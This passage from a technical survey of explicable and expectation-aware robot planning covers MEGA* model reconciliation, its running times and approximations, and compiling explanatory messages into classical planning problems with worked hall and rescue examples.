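| Type of plan | Corrections | Cost of the plan | Extra cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best for the agent | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1 + 3α |
| explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 10.5α |

These averages come from different numbers of cases (124, 25 and 40 respectively), so treating them as three options for one robot is only an illustration. The explicable plan has the lowest score until α ≈ 0.13, where 10.5α = 1 + 3α. The balanced plan is then best until α = 0.5, where 1 + 3α = 2.5, and above that the robot keeps to its own plan. At α = 0.3, the robot's own plan scores 2.5, the balanced plan 1.9 and the explicable plan 3.15. Going from 2.5 corrections to one adds 3 units to the plan's cost, and going from one to none adds another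 7.5.

### Rovers and bartenders

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the planner on altered versions of two standard planning domains, Rover and Barman. In the altered Rover domain, a Mars rover can carry rock and soil samples at the same time, so it no longer has to empty its store between them. A Martian has learned how the rover works by spying on an older, more cautious version. The Martian believes the rover has to collect soil whenever it collects rock, and has to send back soil and rock data from a place before photographing anything there. In one problem, the rover only has to drive to a suitable spot and take a picture. The Martian expects it to collect soil, send the data, empty its store, collect rock, send that data, and only then take the picture.

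The robot bartender has two hands, and its customers think it needs one free while the other does several jobs, such as filling a glass or shaking a cocktail. They therefore expect it to put the glass down before it picks up the shaker. But the robot can do these jobs with one hand, so it can hold the glass and the shaker from the start.

In both domains, the planner chose longer plans with short explanations when α was low, and shorter plans with longer explanations as α rose. In the rover problems, it was producing the smallest explanation of the rover's own best plan by α = 1. Those explanations could need up to six corrections, so α = m, which is guaranteed to be large enough, can be much larger than necessary in practice.

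### Where the time goes

With m differences, there are 2ᵐ possible corrected models: four with two differences, 128 with seven and 1,024 with ten. MEGA\* has to find an optimal plan in each one it examines. The table gives the running time in seconds for three problems in each domain, with the number of corrections in the explanation in brackets.

| Problem | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
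|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 1.22 (0) | 5.83 (1) | 143.84 (3) |
| Rover 2 | 1.79 (1) | 125.64 (5) | 1,061.82 (6) |
| Rover 3 | 8.35 (0) | 10.46 (2) | 53.22 (3) |
| Barman 1 | 18.70 (2) | 163.94 (6) | 5,576.06 (6) |
| Barman 2 | 2.43 (2) | 57.83 (4) | 953.47 (6) |
| Barman 3 | 45.32 (2) | 4,183.55 (5) | 5,061.50 (6) |

The first Barman problem goes from under 19 seconds to more than an hour and a half. The number of corrections in the explanation also matters, because the search tries smaller explanations first. With ten differences, it has to examine 56 models before it reaches any with three corrections, and 638 before it reaches any with six. If the explanations in the table are the ones at which the search stopped, this helps account for the pattern in the last column, where the two problems with three corrections took one to two and a half minutes and those with six took between 16 and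 93 minutes. The remaining variation presumably comes from how hard the planning problems are. The first two Barman problems both have ten differences and six corrections, yet one took almost six times as long as the other.

In the 2019 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues reply that the agent spends this time during planning. In the earlier approach, the search for an explanation starts only once the plan is ready, so someone who asks for one has to wait. MEGA\* already has the explanation when it presents the plan. This helps when the robot plans overnight and a supervisor approves the plan in the morning. It helps much less on a rescue mission, where the robot discovers a blocked corridor and the commander has to wait for a new plan. Working out the options in advance for every α doesn't help there either, because the discovery changes M_R and the search has to start again.

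They also describe the times as within the limits of the optimal-planning track of the International Planning Competition. That track usually allows 30 minutes per problem, and three of the Barman times are well over that.

They also suggest speeding up the search with the heuristics from earlier work on searching through models, which they consider equally applicable. This seems optimistic for the main heuristic, which skips corrections that affect neither the agent's plan nor the plan that beats it. MEGA\* has not yet chosen the agent's plan, so the correction that leads to the best compromise may affect only some third plan, and the heuristic could skip it.

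### What the tested version can miss

The times in the table are for MEGA-approx, an approximate version of the algorithm that checks only the first optimal plan the planner finds in each model. If the agent cannot carry out that plan, the search rejects the model. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this version because a model can have many optimal plans, and the full algorithm may have to check whether the agent can carry out each one. On an open grid, for example, there are 184,756 shortest routes to a square ten columns across and ten rows up.

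In the hall example, suppose the observer thinks that crossing the courtyard costs 5, the same as going round. Before any corrections, she has two best plans, and the robot can carry out one of them. The full algorithm finds that the robot can go round without sending a message, for a score of 2α. If the approximate version finds the courtyard route first, it rejects M_H. At α = 0.1, the robot then tells her that the courtyard is locked and still goes round, for a score of 1.2 instead of 0.2.

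The approximate version can also return an explanation that is larger than necessary for the agent's own best plan. Suppose instead that the observer thinks the courtyard route costs 3. Once she knows about the key and the trolley, the door and the courtyard are equally good in her model. If the planner finds the courtyard route first, it keeps searching until it has corrected all three beliefs, although two corrections would have been enough. Which plan it finds first depends on how it breaks ties, which is unrelated to the observer.

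The approximate version always returns a solution, because if it rejects every other model, it eventually reaches M_R, where any optimal plan is optimal for the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss balanced solutions, and that it loses the guarantees of the smallest explanation and of the most explicable plan at α = 0. In 2017, however, they had claimed both guarantees for a procedure that checked only one optimal plan per model. The 2017 report and the 2019 paper give identical running times, but the first attributes them to MEGA and the second to MEGA-approx. Neither gives times for the full algorithm, which would presumably have taken longer in models with many optimal plans.

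Sreedharan and colleagues, three of whom had developed MEGA\*, made the same criticism more bluntly in their 2019 paper on expectation-aware planning. They said the algorithm the group had actually studied was incomplete and might not find the optimal balanced plan. The complete version would have to list all the optimal plans in every model it examined, which they called extremely inefficient.

A search can be complete without listing every optimal plan. If actions cost the same in both models, all the plans that are optimal in a corrected model and that the agent can carry out cost the agent the same amount. The search then needs only one of them, and a planner could look for it directly by keeping track of both models at once. That would remove the problem with ties, but there would still be up to 2ᵐ models to examine.

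### Attempts to avoid the search

A language model might be able to guess which corrections are worth trying. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on two related problems in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* The first is to change a planning model so that an unsolvable task has a solution, and the second is to change it so that a given plan that fails will work. Neither problem involves an observer or requires an optimal plan.

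The test problems were made by removing one to four facts from the initial states of working problems in five domains, which ensured that a sensible repair existed. For a cleaning robot in a blocked room, moving a chair counted as sensible, but removing a wall did not. GPT-4 on its own found working repairs for 399 of 564 unsolvable problems, of which 136 were also sensible, and for 493 of 563 invalid plans, of which 264 were also sensible.

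Caglar and colleagues compared this with a conventional search that stopped after two hours or a fixed number of steps, with the language model choosing among the repairs the search found. They concluded that the language model did better alone. For unsolvable problems, though, the search found working repairs more often in three of the five domains. In a travel domain it repaired all 245 problems, while GPT-4 alone repaired 164. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably do better.

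They tried another combination that would be easier to adapt to MEGA\*. The language model ranks up to 20 changes by how reasonable they are, and the program gives each change a penalty larger than the combined penalties of all those ranked above it. An ordinary search then looks for the set of changes that works and has the lowest total penalty. This method tries plausible changes first and returns only repairs that it has checked, but it fails if the necessary change is missing from the list.

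The saving would probably be smaller for balanced plans, because it takes much longer to check that a plan is the best than to check that it works. A good guess reduces the number of models to examine but not the time each one takes. A planner that tried only the suggested corrections could confirm that an explanation works, but not that it is the smallest possible.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect users of an assistive robot to fully describe what they believe about it, so its method does not use an explicit M_H. Instead, a language model compares the user's question with the robot's records and predicts where the user's beliefs differ from those records. The method can explain any difference, not only those that make a plan look suboptimal. But it explains after the user asks a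 question, whereas MEGA\* takes the explanation into account when choosing the plan.

The requirement that the plan be optimal is also questionable. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a robot whose battery drains as it drives. Optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, so a search that needs an optimal plan in every model cannot be guaranteed to work. The paper also expresses doubt that explanations need optimal plans in general.

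In their 2024 article, Sreedharan and colleagues keep the trade-off between plan and explanation but avoid searching through the differences between the models. They treat each correction as an action the agent can take, so an ordinary planner can decide what to explain the same way it decides where to go.

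## Plans that contain their own explanations

To correct an observer's belief, a robot has to send her a message. Like opening a door, sending a message has a cost, may be possible only in certain places, and changes something, in this case what she believes. In *Planning with Explanatory Actions*, an early version of their work on expectation-aware planning, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) therefore include messages among the planner's actions, with costs, preconditions and effects like the rest.

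Each node in this search is therefore an ordinary state that also records what the observer believes, rather than a whole planning model as in Chakraborti and colleagues' MEGA\*. A message is one step from one state to another. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning*, a plain-language account of the work, that perhaps the biggest surprise was that a classical planning problem could express all of this.

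### The problem to solve

An expectation-aware planning problem consists of the two models, Ψ = ⟨M_R, M_H⟩. A valid solution is a pair ⟨E, π⟩, where E is a set of corrections and π is a plan, such that

- π is valid in M_R, so the agent can carry it out and reach its goal;
- π is valid in M_H + E, so the observer can follow it to what she takes to be the goal.

If the agent can reach its goal, a valid solution exists, because correcting every difference turns M_H into M_R. The interesting solutions are those that need less explanation. The definition uses the weaker of the two standards for a plan that makes sense. Ensuring that the plan is the best one in the observer's model requires a further test.

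The planner returns a single sequence that mixes messages with physical actions. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues call this a self-explaining plan because some of its actions help people understand the others.

### Building the compiled problem

The compiled problem must represent what is true, what the observer believes, how each action changes both, and how messages change her expectations. It does this by adding two kinds of fluent and three kinds of action.

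Every fluent p has a belief copy, B(p), which is true when the observer believes p. If the door is shut but the observer thinks it is open, "door open" is false and B(door open) is true.

Each model difference has a switch, μ, which is on when the differing item is part of her model. A switch μ⁺ stands for something in M_R that M_H lacks, so it starts off and a message turns it on. A switch μ⁻ stands for something she wrongly believes, so it starts on and a message turns it off. For a difference in the initial state, the belief copy can serve as the switch, because a message such as "the door is shut" can make B(door open) false.

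Each action a that the agent can take becomes a new action with these preconditions:

pre(a_R) ∪ {B(p) : p in both pre(a_R) and pre(a_H)}
∪ {μ⁺(p) → B(p) : p in pre(a_R) only}
∪ {μ⁻(p) → B(p) : p in pre(a_H) only}.

The agent's own preconditions must always be true, and the observer must also believe that every precondition currently in her model is true. This second requirement applies from the start if both models contain the precondition, and while the switch is on if only one does.

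Effects follow the same pattern. The action's effects in M_R apply to the ordinary fluents, and the effects the observer currently expects apply to the belief copies. If she does not know about an effect, it changes the belief copy only when the switch for that effect is on.

Each explanatory action turns on a μ⁺ or turns off a μ⁻, and its cost is the cost of communicating that correction.

Every plan begins with a start action and ends with a finish action. The start action makes true everything in the agent's initial state, the belief copy of everything in the observer's, and all the μ⁻ switches. The finish action's preconditions are that the agent's goals are true and that the observer believes the goals in her model have been met, again with switches for the goals on which the two models differ. For instance, if she thinks the robot has orders to leave the door open, the robot must either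 leave it open, as far as she can tell, or tell her that there is no such order. The finish action makes a single marker fluent true, and that fluent is the only goal of the compiled problem.

### A message that narrows what the observer will accept

Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move from point P1 to point P2 only if the path is clear. The observer thinks the robot can drive through any debris.

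| | Robot's model | Compiled problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | at P1; path clear | at P1; path clear; B(at P1); if μ⁺ is on, B(path clear) |
| Makes true | at P2 | at P2; B(at P2) |
| Makes false | at P1 | at P1; B(at P1) |

The explanatory action is to tell her that moving from P1 to P2 requires a clear path. It has no preconditions, and its only effect is to turn on μ⁺.

After the message, she finds the move possible only if she believes the path is clear, whereas before she found it possible regardless. The message can therefore rule plans out for her but can never make one acceptable, so a planner that needs only a plan that works in both models has no reason to send it. The robot would send it to explain why it is not taking a shortcut through the debris, which is a question about the best plan. To help a plan work in her model, a message has to make the model allow more plans,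 for example by removing a precondition she wrongly assumed or telling her about an effect she doesn't know.

### Two routes and two false beliefs

The robot in the hall is again on its way to the ward, either through the door or the long way round. The observer has two false beliefs. She thinks the door is already open, and she thinks that opening it takes a key, which she knows the robot does not have. A message costs 1. The compiled problem has these actions, apart from the start and finish:

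| Action | What must be true | What she must believe | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | in hall | in hall; has key, if the key switch is on | door open, in fact and in her beliefs | 2 |
| Go through door | in hall, door open | in hall, door open | in ward instead of hall, in fact and in her beliefs | 1 |
| Go round | in hall | in hall | in ward instead of hall, in fact and in her beliefs | 5 |
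| Say that the door takes no key | – | – | key switch goes off | 1 |
| Say that the door is shut | – | – | she stops believing that the door is open | 1 |

After the start action, the robot cannot go through the door because it is shut, although the observer would see nothing wrong with that action. The robot cannot open the door either, even though that would work, because the key switch is on and the observer does not believe the robot has a key. It can only go round or send a message.

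The route through the door runs like this:

| Step | True | She believes | Key switch | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | in hall | in hall, door open | on | 0 |
| Say that the door takes no key | in hall | in hall, door open | off | 1 |
| Open door | in hall, door open | in hall, door open | off | 3 |
| Go through door | in ward, door open | in ward, door open | off | 4 |

The long way round takes one step:

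| Step | True | She believes | Key switch | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | in hall | in hall, door open | on | 0 |
| Go round | in ward | in ward, door open | on | 5 |

Both routes end in a state that allows the finish action, and an optimal planner chooses the door route, which has a total cost of 4. If a message cost 3 instead, the door route would cost 6 and the robot would go round without sending a message. The cost of a message plays the same role as the weight α in MEGA\*, with a cost of e per message corresponding to α = 1/e. It is more flexible because a designer can give each message its own cost.

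The robot doesn't tell the observer that the door is shut, and doesn't need to, because opening it makes her belief true. But she still expects the robot to walk straight through, so although both plans work in her model, neither is the best one there. The compiled problem alone gives the planner no reason to send another message to address this.

### Why every plan for the compiled problem is a solution

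The correctness theorem has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that every plan for the compiled problem gives a valid solution, with the messages as E and the remaining actions as π. Completeness means that every valid solution corresponds to some plan for the compiled problem.

Soundness holds because the compiled problem runs two simulations at once. After each step, the ordinary fluents describe the state that M_R predicts, and the belief copies describe the state that the observer's model predicts. An action is available only when both simulations allow it, and the finish action is available only when both have reached their goals. Completeness holds because any valid solution can be carried out in the compiled problem by sending all the messages in E first and then executing π. Every action in π is possible in both M_R and the observer's corrected model, so the compiled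 problem allows it.

A planner that always finds a plan when one exists will therefore always find a valid solution when one exists. If it also guarantees the lowest cost, that solution will have the lowest possible combined cost of acting and explaining. Sreedharan and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, the 2020 version is the first complete solution to planning with diverging expectations that classical planners can handle.

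The soundness argument needs care once messages can arrive partway through a plan. The Fetch robot's operator, for example, does not know that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking in the arm lowers it. Suppose the robot picks up the block, tucks, moves, and only then tells her that moving requires a lowered torso. When the robot moved, the switch for that rule was off, so the move looked fine to her, and the compiled plan can go on to reach its goal. But if she rechecks the whole plan with the new rule, the move looks impossible because she still thinks the torso was up, and the corrections and the plan no longer form a valid solution.

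Sreedharan and colleagues describe a way to prevent this. Each action and fluent gets an "unused" marker, which is true at the start. Taking an action permanently removes its marker and the markers of all the fluents that appear in it. An explanation about an action or an initial fact has the matching marker as a precondition, so it must come before the plan first relies on what it explains. They present this as a helpful rule of thumb, but when messages can come mid-plan, it also rules out cases like the late torso message.

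### Restrictions that keep the encoding small

Planning with beliefs is known as epistemic planning. The problem is undecidable in its most general form, where agents can hold beliefs about one another's beliefs without limit. One way to make it manageable is to restrict the beliefs and translate the restricted problem into classical planning. Christian Muise had developed such a translation with other colleagues, and Sreedharan, Muise and two others adapted it for expectation-aware planning. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account.

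Their translation allows nested beliefs up to a fixed depth. In one of their examples, Larry knows that his daughter has been promoted and plans to tell Moe. Moe has already heard, and assumes that Larry knows about the promotion but doesn't know that Moe has heard. The translation creates a separate fluent for every statement of the form "Larry believes that Moe considers it possible that …". With three agents and a single fact, there are 14 such statements at one level of nesting, 86 at two and 518 at three, before removing repetitions such as "Larry believes that Larry believes". According to *What you get is what you see* (2019), Muise and colleagues' planner typically solves its tasks quickly, but the time to generate the fluents and conditional effects grows exponentially with the size of the original problem.

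Expectation-aware planning avoids this growth by modeling the observer's beliefs only one level deep. The agent considers what she believes about the task and about how the agent's actions work, but not what she thinks the agent believes about her.

The observer is also never in doubt. She believes each fluent is true or believes it is false, so the fluent and its belief copy are enough. Muise and colleagues allow for doubt, and even at one level of belief they need six statements for one fact and one observer: the fact, its negation, whether she believes each, and whether she considers each possible.

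This assumption also removes a good deal of bookkeeping. When an agent in Muise and colleagues' system learns a secret, the translation makes four changes to keep the agent's beliefs consistent. It adds that the agent believes the secret and considers it possible, and it deletes that the agent believes the opposite and that the agent does not believe the secret. Another rule applies when it is unclear whether an action has had an effect. If it is unclear whether Moe trusts Larry, then after Larry speaks, Moe should at least stop being certain that Larry's news is false. An observer with definite beliefs needs neither rule. However, the model must then represent a commander who has no idea whether a door is locked as believing either that it is locked or that it is unlocked.

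Each of her beliefs must also be about a single fact. She can believe that the north end of a tunnel is flooded, but she can't believe that one end is flooded without knowing which. Muise and colleagues accept the same limit, and point out that classical planners typically don't support such either-or statements even about the world.

All communication is public, so the observer receives every message and the agent knows that she has. In one of Muise and colleagues' test problems, agents move between two rooms and only those in the same room hear a secret, so the planner has to work out who was present. With one observer who hears everything, an explanatory action can directly update the record of what she believes. The agent also has to assume that she takes in what she hears. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that this is often untrue and suggest giving messages uncertain effects, but then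 the problem is no longer one of classical planning.

Finally, the observer only watches, so the agent does not have to plan around her actions. The agent also knows her model from the start, which is probably the hardest assumption to meet in practice.

### Deciding when and how to explain

MEGA\* returns a plan and a set of corrections with no order between them. Someone can decide afterwards when to send each correction, but the search does not check whether sending it then will be possible or what it will cost. In the compiled problem, each message has a place in the action sequence and can have preconditions like any other action.

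Suppose the robot in the hall can get a radio signal only at a window. Going to the window costs 1, and so does coming back. To use the door, the robot now has to go to the window, send the message about the key, return, open the door and go through, which costs 6 in total. Going round still costs 5, so the robot does that instead. The designer only has to add a location for the window, two movements and one precondition on the messages to model this. MEGA\* would still count a single correction, at the same cost as before.

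A robot may also have several ways to convey the same correction. Sreedharan and colleagues mention speech and mixed reality, in which the robot projects images into the observer's view. If each is a separate explanatory action with its own cost and preconditions, the planner can, for example, use a projection where the observer is close enough to see it and speech elsewhere.

Messages in the middle of a plan make most sense when the observer is watching it unfold. A robot on a long mission can then explain each surprise shortly before it happens, so the commander doesn't have to remember a list given at the beginning. Someone who has to approve the plan needs the whole explanation before it starts, and the planner can ensure that by allowing explanatory actions only at the start.

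### Actions that inform as a side effect

An observer can also learn from the robot's physical actions. On the rescue map, the commander believes that the door at P8 is locked. If she sees the robot open it, she learns without being told that it was unlocked. Sreedharan and colleagues give another example, in which a robot shows that a passage is clear by driving down it.

To include this, the designer adds the new belief to the effects of the physical action. In the book's version of the door, the robot can always try the handle, and the door opens if it is unlocked:

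- in the robot's model: if the door is unlocked, it becomes open;
- in the compiled problem: if the door is unlocked, it becomes open, and the observer believes both that it is open and that it was unlocked.

The planner can then compare demonstrating a fact with stating it. If a message has a cost of 4 and passing an open door adds 2 to the plan's cost, showing the observer that the door is open is better than telling them. This option isn't available in a search through the observer's models, where only explicit corrections can change a model.

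How the designer writes the action affects whether the robot needs to send a message. In the version above, being unlocked is a condition on the effect, so the robot can take the action whatever the observer believes. If being unlocked were instead a precondition in both models, the compiled action would require B(door unlocked) beforehand. The robot would then have to tell the observer that the door was unlocked before opening it, so letting her see the door open could no longer replace the message. For a robot working alone, the two descriptions are nearly interchangeable.

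Sreedharan and colleagues say that these extra beliefs can come from experts in the task or from a simple rule, such as assuming that when a conditional effect occurs, the observer infers its condition. They suggest limiting the rule to fluents that the plan has not yet used, so that the robot does not expect the observer to reason backwards through everything it has done. Each added belief is still a guess about what a person will conclude. A commander who sees a supposedly locked door open may decide that the robot forced it or that someone else had a key. She may also wonder why the robot is heading for a locked door until it opens, and the compiled problem assigns no cost to that confusion.

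Some side effects on beliefs are harmful. *Epistemic Side Effects* (2022) defines the term as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective allowed but did not specify. A robot that tidies a kitchen may leave its owner with false beliefs about where the utensils are. Another might spoil a surprise party by mentioning the cake it baked. The compiled problem can represent the first case because it records both where the utensils are and where the observer thinks they are, so a designer could require the two to match at the end. Without that requirement, the finish action checks only the observer's beliefs about the goal, and a plan may leave her mistaken about everything else.

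### What the encoding asks of a planner

The compiled problem uses conditional effects, which happen only if some fluent has the right value when the agent takes the action. In the basic form of classical planning, an action's effects always happen. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2011) illustrates the difference with the typesetting program LaTeX. Running LaTeX always produces a document, but the citations in it are correct only if a bibliography file already exists.

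The encoding needs conditional effects because what the observer expects from an action depends on what the agent has told her. When the Fetch robot tucks in its arm, its torso goes down regardless of what she believes. But she believes the torso is down only if the robot has already told her about that effect, so B(torso lowered) has to depend on a switch that records whether it has.

If the planner does not support conditional effects, the designer can split the action into two versions, one that requires the switch to be on and changes the belief, and one that requires it to be off and leaves the belief unchanged. An action with three unknown effects, each with its own switch, needs eight versions, and one with ten needs 1,024. The number doubles with each difference, as in the search through models, but here only for differences within a single action, so ten differences spread over ten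 actions need only 20 versions. Preconditions such as "if the key switch is on, she believes the robot has a key" can require the same splitting, because they hold either when the switch is off or when she has the belief.

The alternative is to keep the number of actions small and make the plans longer. After each physical action, the plan includes bookkeeping steps that apply the conditional effects one at a time. A plan of 20 actions with ten conditional effects each would need about 200 extra steps. Nebel proved that, in general, no translation can remove conditional effects while keeping the problem description compact and letting plans grow only in proportion to their original length. If plans may grow faster than that, though still polynomially, a compact translation exists.

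A planner that handles conditional effects directly is therefore usually the better choice. Muise and colleagues' translation works with any off-the-shelf planner of this kind, as does the encoding that Sreedharan and colleagues derived from it. The switches also require the planner to test whether a fluent is false, which is a much smaller requirement. Nebel notes general agreement that such preconditions add little to what a planning language can express.

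## When the observer expects the best plan, not just a working one

The compiled problem guarantees only a plan that the observer thinks will work. On the rescue map, if messages add little to the plan's cost, the lowest-cost solution is the robot's own route with a single message that P2–P3 is clear. The commander would still wonder why the robot avoids P16–P17. A second message would answer her question, but an ordinary planner omits it because it adds to the cost and makes no new plan possible.

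Sreedharan and colleagues recognise this limit in their 2019 work and trace it to the compiled problem, which contains only plans that work in both models. The planner therefore never considers the route through P16, which works only in the commander's model.

If actions cost the same in both models, the lowest-cost solution falls short only when the observer, after hearing the agent's messages, can still see a better plan that the agent cannot carry out. If the agent could carry it out, the planner would have chosen that plan with the same messages, at a lower total cost. To find such plans, the planner has to plan in the observer's model alone.

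### Testing each plan at the goal

The 2019 remedy leaves the compiled problem as it is and changes what happens when the search finds a complete plan:

1. The planner separates the plan into its messages, E, and its physical actions, π.
2. It applies E to the observer's model and finds the cost of the best plan there, C\*(M_H + E).
3. If π costs no more than that, the planner returns the plan. Otherwise it rejects the plan and continues the search.

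The search reaches complete plans in order of total cost, so the first one to pass is the lowest-cost plan that the observer will also consider the best.

Take the robot in the hall again, with an observer who thinks that the door is already open and that opening it takes a key. Opening the door costs 2, going through it costs 1, going round costs 5 and each message costs 1. The search considers these plans:

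| Messages | Physical actions | Total cost | Best plan in her corrected model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the door takes no key | open door, go through | 4 | go through (1) | rejected |
| none | go round | 5 | go through (1) | rejected |
| the door takes no key; the door is shut | open door, go through | 5 | open door, go through (3) | accepted |

Without the test, the planner would have returned the plan in the first row. The test adds one message and leaves the robot's movements unchanged.

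It also requires a small change to the encoding, a separate switch for each message that records whether the agent has sent it. When the two models disagree about the initial state, the record of what the observer believes can no longer double as the record of what the agent has told her. Once the robot has opened the door, she believes it is open whether or not the robot first told her it was shut, so without the switches the first and third plans would end in the same state. A\* normally keeps only the lowest-cost route to each state, so it would discard the third plan before testing it.

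### What the tests cost

Each test is a separate optimal planning problem. One call to an off-the-shelf planner is not enough, because the planner returns an optimal plan for the compiled problem and stops. The designer needs a planner whose goal test can be changed, and that planner must call another for each new set of corrections it reaches.

Not every plan needs a new call, because the best plan in the observer's model depends only on which corrections she has received. The planner can store that plan's cost for each set of corrections and look it up later. In the hall, the search might later find a plan in which the robot says that the door takes no key and then goes round. The first test already showed that the best plan after this message costs 1, so the planner can reject the new plan immediately.

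Sreedharan and colleagues say that this limits the number of tests to what the earlier search for a fixed plan's explanation would need. The reason is easiest to see when all messages cost the same. Suppose the agent's best plan needs k corrections. Any plan with more corrections costs more in total, because its physical actions cost at least as much and its messages cost more. The search therefore finishes before it tests any set of more than k corrections. The earlier search also works up from small sets to sets of k, so the two searches can differ only in how many sets of exactly k they test.

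The new search can also skip sets of corrections that the old one has to examine, because it tests a corrected model only after finding a plan that works both there and in the agent's model. If there were no long way round to the ward, for example, it would never test a model in which the observer still thinks the door takes a key. But where many sets of corrections allow a workable plan, the search may still need up to 2ᵐ tests for m differences, each of which means planning in a corrected model.

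Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that successive tests could share parts of their searches. This seems promising because the models may differ by only one correction. Their experiments used the simplest version, which runs each test from scratch.

### Guiding the search towards useful messages

A message can be worth sending because it makes a plan work in the observer's model, or because it rules out a plan she would have preferred. The usual heuristics for the compiled problem account for only the first benefit, because their estimates come from that problem, which excludes plans that work only in her model.

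Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a term γ to the heuristic, proportional to

|h_H(s) − h_E(s)|,

where h_H(s) estimates the remaining cost in the observer's corrected model and h_E(s) estimates it in the compiled problem. A large difference suggests that she can see a much shorter way to the goal than the agent can take.

With exact estimates, this would give the robot in the hall a useful signal. After the robot says that the door takes no key, the observer expects a remaining cost of 1, but the robot's remaining cost is 3, a difference of 2. After the robot also says that the door is shut, both costs are 3 and the difference is 0. The search can therefore use the difference to prioritize the second message before it reaches a complete plan.

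The extra term can make the heuristic overestimate, which normally means that A\* may return a suboptimal plan. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that A\* still returns an optimal plan if γ is always smaller than the gap in cost between an optimal plan and the next-best one. The estimate for a state on an optimal path is then too high by less than this gap, so A\* continues along that path before it accepts a worse plan. Their theorem covers an ordinary planning problem. When the planner also tests plans and rejects some, the relevant gap is between the lowest-cost plan that passes and the next-best one that passes, and this gap can be smaller.

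### A penalty instead of a strict test

The test rejects a plan however slightly it falls short of the best one in the observer's model. A designer may prefer to let the agent leave her a little puzzled if a full explanation would take too long. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues give a general score for this,

α · C(π) + β · C(E) + γ · C_IE(π, M_H + E).

C(π) is the cost of the physical actions, and C(E) is the cost of the messages. C_IE is a penalty for how odd the plan still looks after the explanation, and α, β and γ are weights that the designer chooses. (This γ is different from the one in the heuristic.) The planner adds the penalty to the cost of the last action in the plan, so an odd plan has a higher total cost, but the planner can still choose it.

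The simplest penalty is the amount by which the plan costs more than the best one in her corrected model. With α = β = 1, the main options in the hall are:

| Messages | Physical actions | Cost before penalty | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the door takes no key | open door, go through | 4 | 2γ | 4 + 2γ |
| none | go round | 5 | 4γ | 5 + 4γ |
| the door takes no key; the door is shut | open door, go through | 5 | 0 | 5 |
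| the door is shut | go round | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If γ is below 0.5, the robot sends only one message, which leaves the observer wondering why it did not walk straight through. If γ is above 0.5, it sends both messages. At γ = 0, the planner ignores the observer's preferences and returns the lowest-cost plan that works in both models, while a very large γ has the same effect as the strict test.

The shape of the penalty also matters. In the book's rescue map example, the penalty grows exponentially with the extra cost, and a message costs 50. If the exponential is eˣ, a plan three units worse than the commander expects has a penalty of about 20, and one four units worse has a penalty of about 55. The robot would accept three units of apparent waste to avoid sending a message, but not four. Nobody has shown that people's irritation grows this way, so the choice of function is a guess.

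Using a penalty instead of the strict test doesn't save the planner the extra work, because both require the cost of the best plan in the observer's corrected model. The search can sometimes stop a little earlier with a penalty, since it can accept a plan that the test would reject, but the planner must still solve another planning problem for each new set of corrections.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the planner can use other measures of how understandable a plan is at the same point in the search. To make the agent's goal clear early, the planner can weigh announcing the goal against showing it through extra moves. To make its behaviour predictable, the agent can commit to certain actions in a certain order, which leaves the observer fewer possible continuations to consider. The planner then scores the plan by the probability the observer would assign to the correct goal or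 continuation.

### The agent's best plan or the best balance

The strict test concerns only the observer's model. A plan can pass it and still cost the agent more than necessary, as when the robot goes round after telling her that the door is shut. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of solution, both of which have to be optimal in the corrected observer's model:

- A balanced plan has the lowest combined cost of acting and explaining, even if the agent knows a better way to reach the goal.
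- An agent-optimal plan must also be optimal in M_R, and among such plans the planner looks for the one with the cheapest explanation.

A delivery robot's operator may want agent-optimal plans, because a wasteful route costs money every day while an explanation takes only a few seconds. A rescue robot with a poor radio link may need balanced plans.

The same search can produce either kind, depending on the price of the messages. The theorem uses the optimality gap, Δ, which is the difference in the agent's model between the cost of an optimal plan and the cost of the next cheapest. If all the explanatory actions together cost no more than Δ, the cheapest plan that passes the test has three properties:

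- its physical actions are optimal for the agent;
- its messages are the minimally complete explanation of those actions;
- no other optimal plan for the agent has a cheaper explanation.

Correcting every difference turns the observer's model into the agent's, so any plan that is optimal for the agent can pass the test, at a total cost of at most C\*(M_R) plus the cost of every message. Any worse plan costs at least C\*(M_R) + Δ, even if it needs no messages. If all the messages together cost less than Δ, explaining an optimal plan always has a lower total cost than switching to a worse one. The search therefore finds the optimal plan with the lowest-cost explanation.

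The proof works only if the messages together cost strictly less than the gap Δ, but the theorem also allows their total cost to equal Δ. Suppose the best plan needs every message, the next best needs none, and the messages together cost exactly Δ. Then both plans have the same total cost, and the planner may return either.

In the hall, the robot's best plan costs 3 and the next best costs 5, so Δ = 2. There are two possible messages, and the theorem guarantees the agent-optimal plan as long as each costs less than 1. If each message costs c, the door route with its full explanation costs 3 + 2c, and going round with the one message it needs costs 5 + c, so the robot prefers going round only when c is above 2. The theorem's limit is lower than most cases require because it covers the worst case, in which the best plan needs every message and the alternative needs none.

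A designer can seldom calculate the gap exactly without solving the problem first, but a lower bound is enough to set the costs that depend on it. If every action costs 1, the gap is at least 1. If action costs are unequal, a safer rule is to find a unit that divides every action's cost exactly, because any two plans with different costs then differ by at least that unit. Sreedharan and colleagues instead use the difference between the lowest action cost and the next lowest, and the book repeats this bound, but it is wrong in general. If one plan is a single action that costs 5 and the other is two actions that cost 3 each, the plans cost 5 and 6, so the gap is 1, but the formula gives 2.

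### What a message is worth on the rescue map

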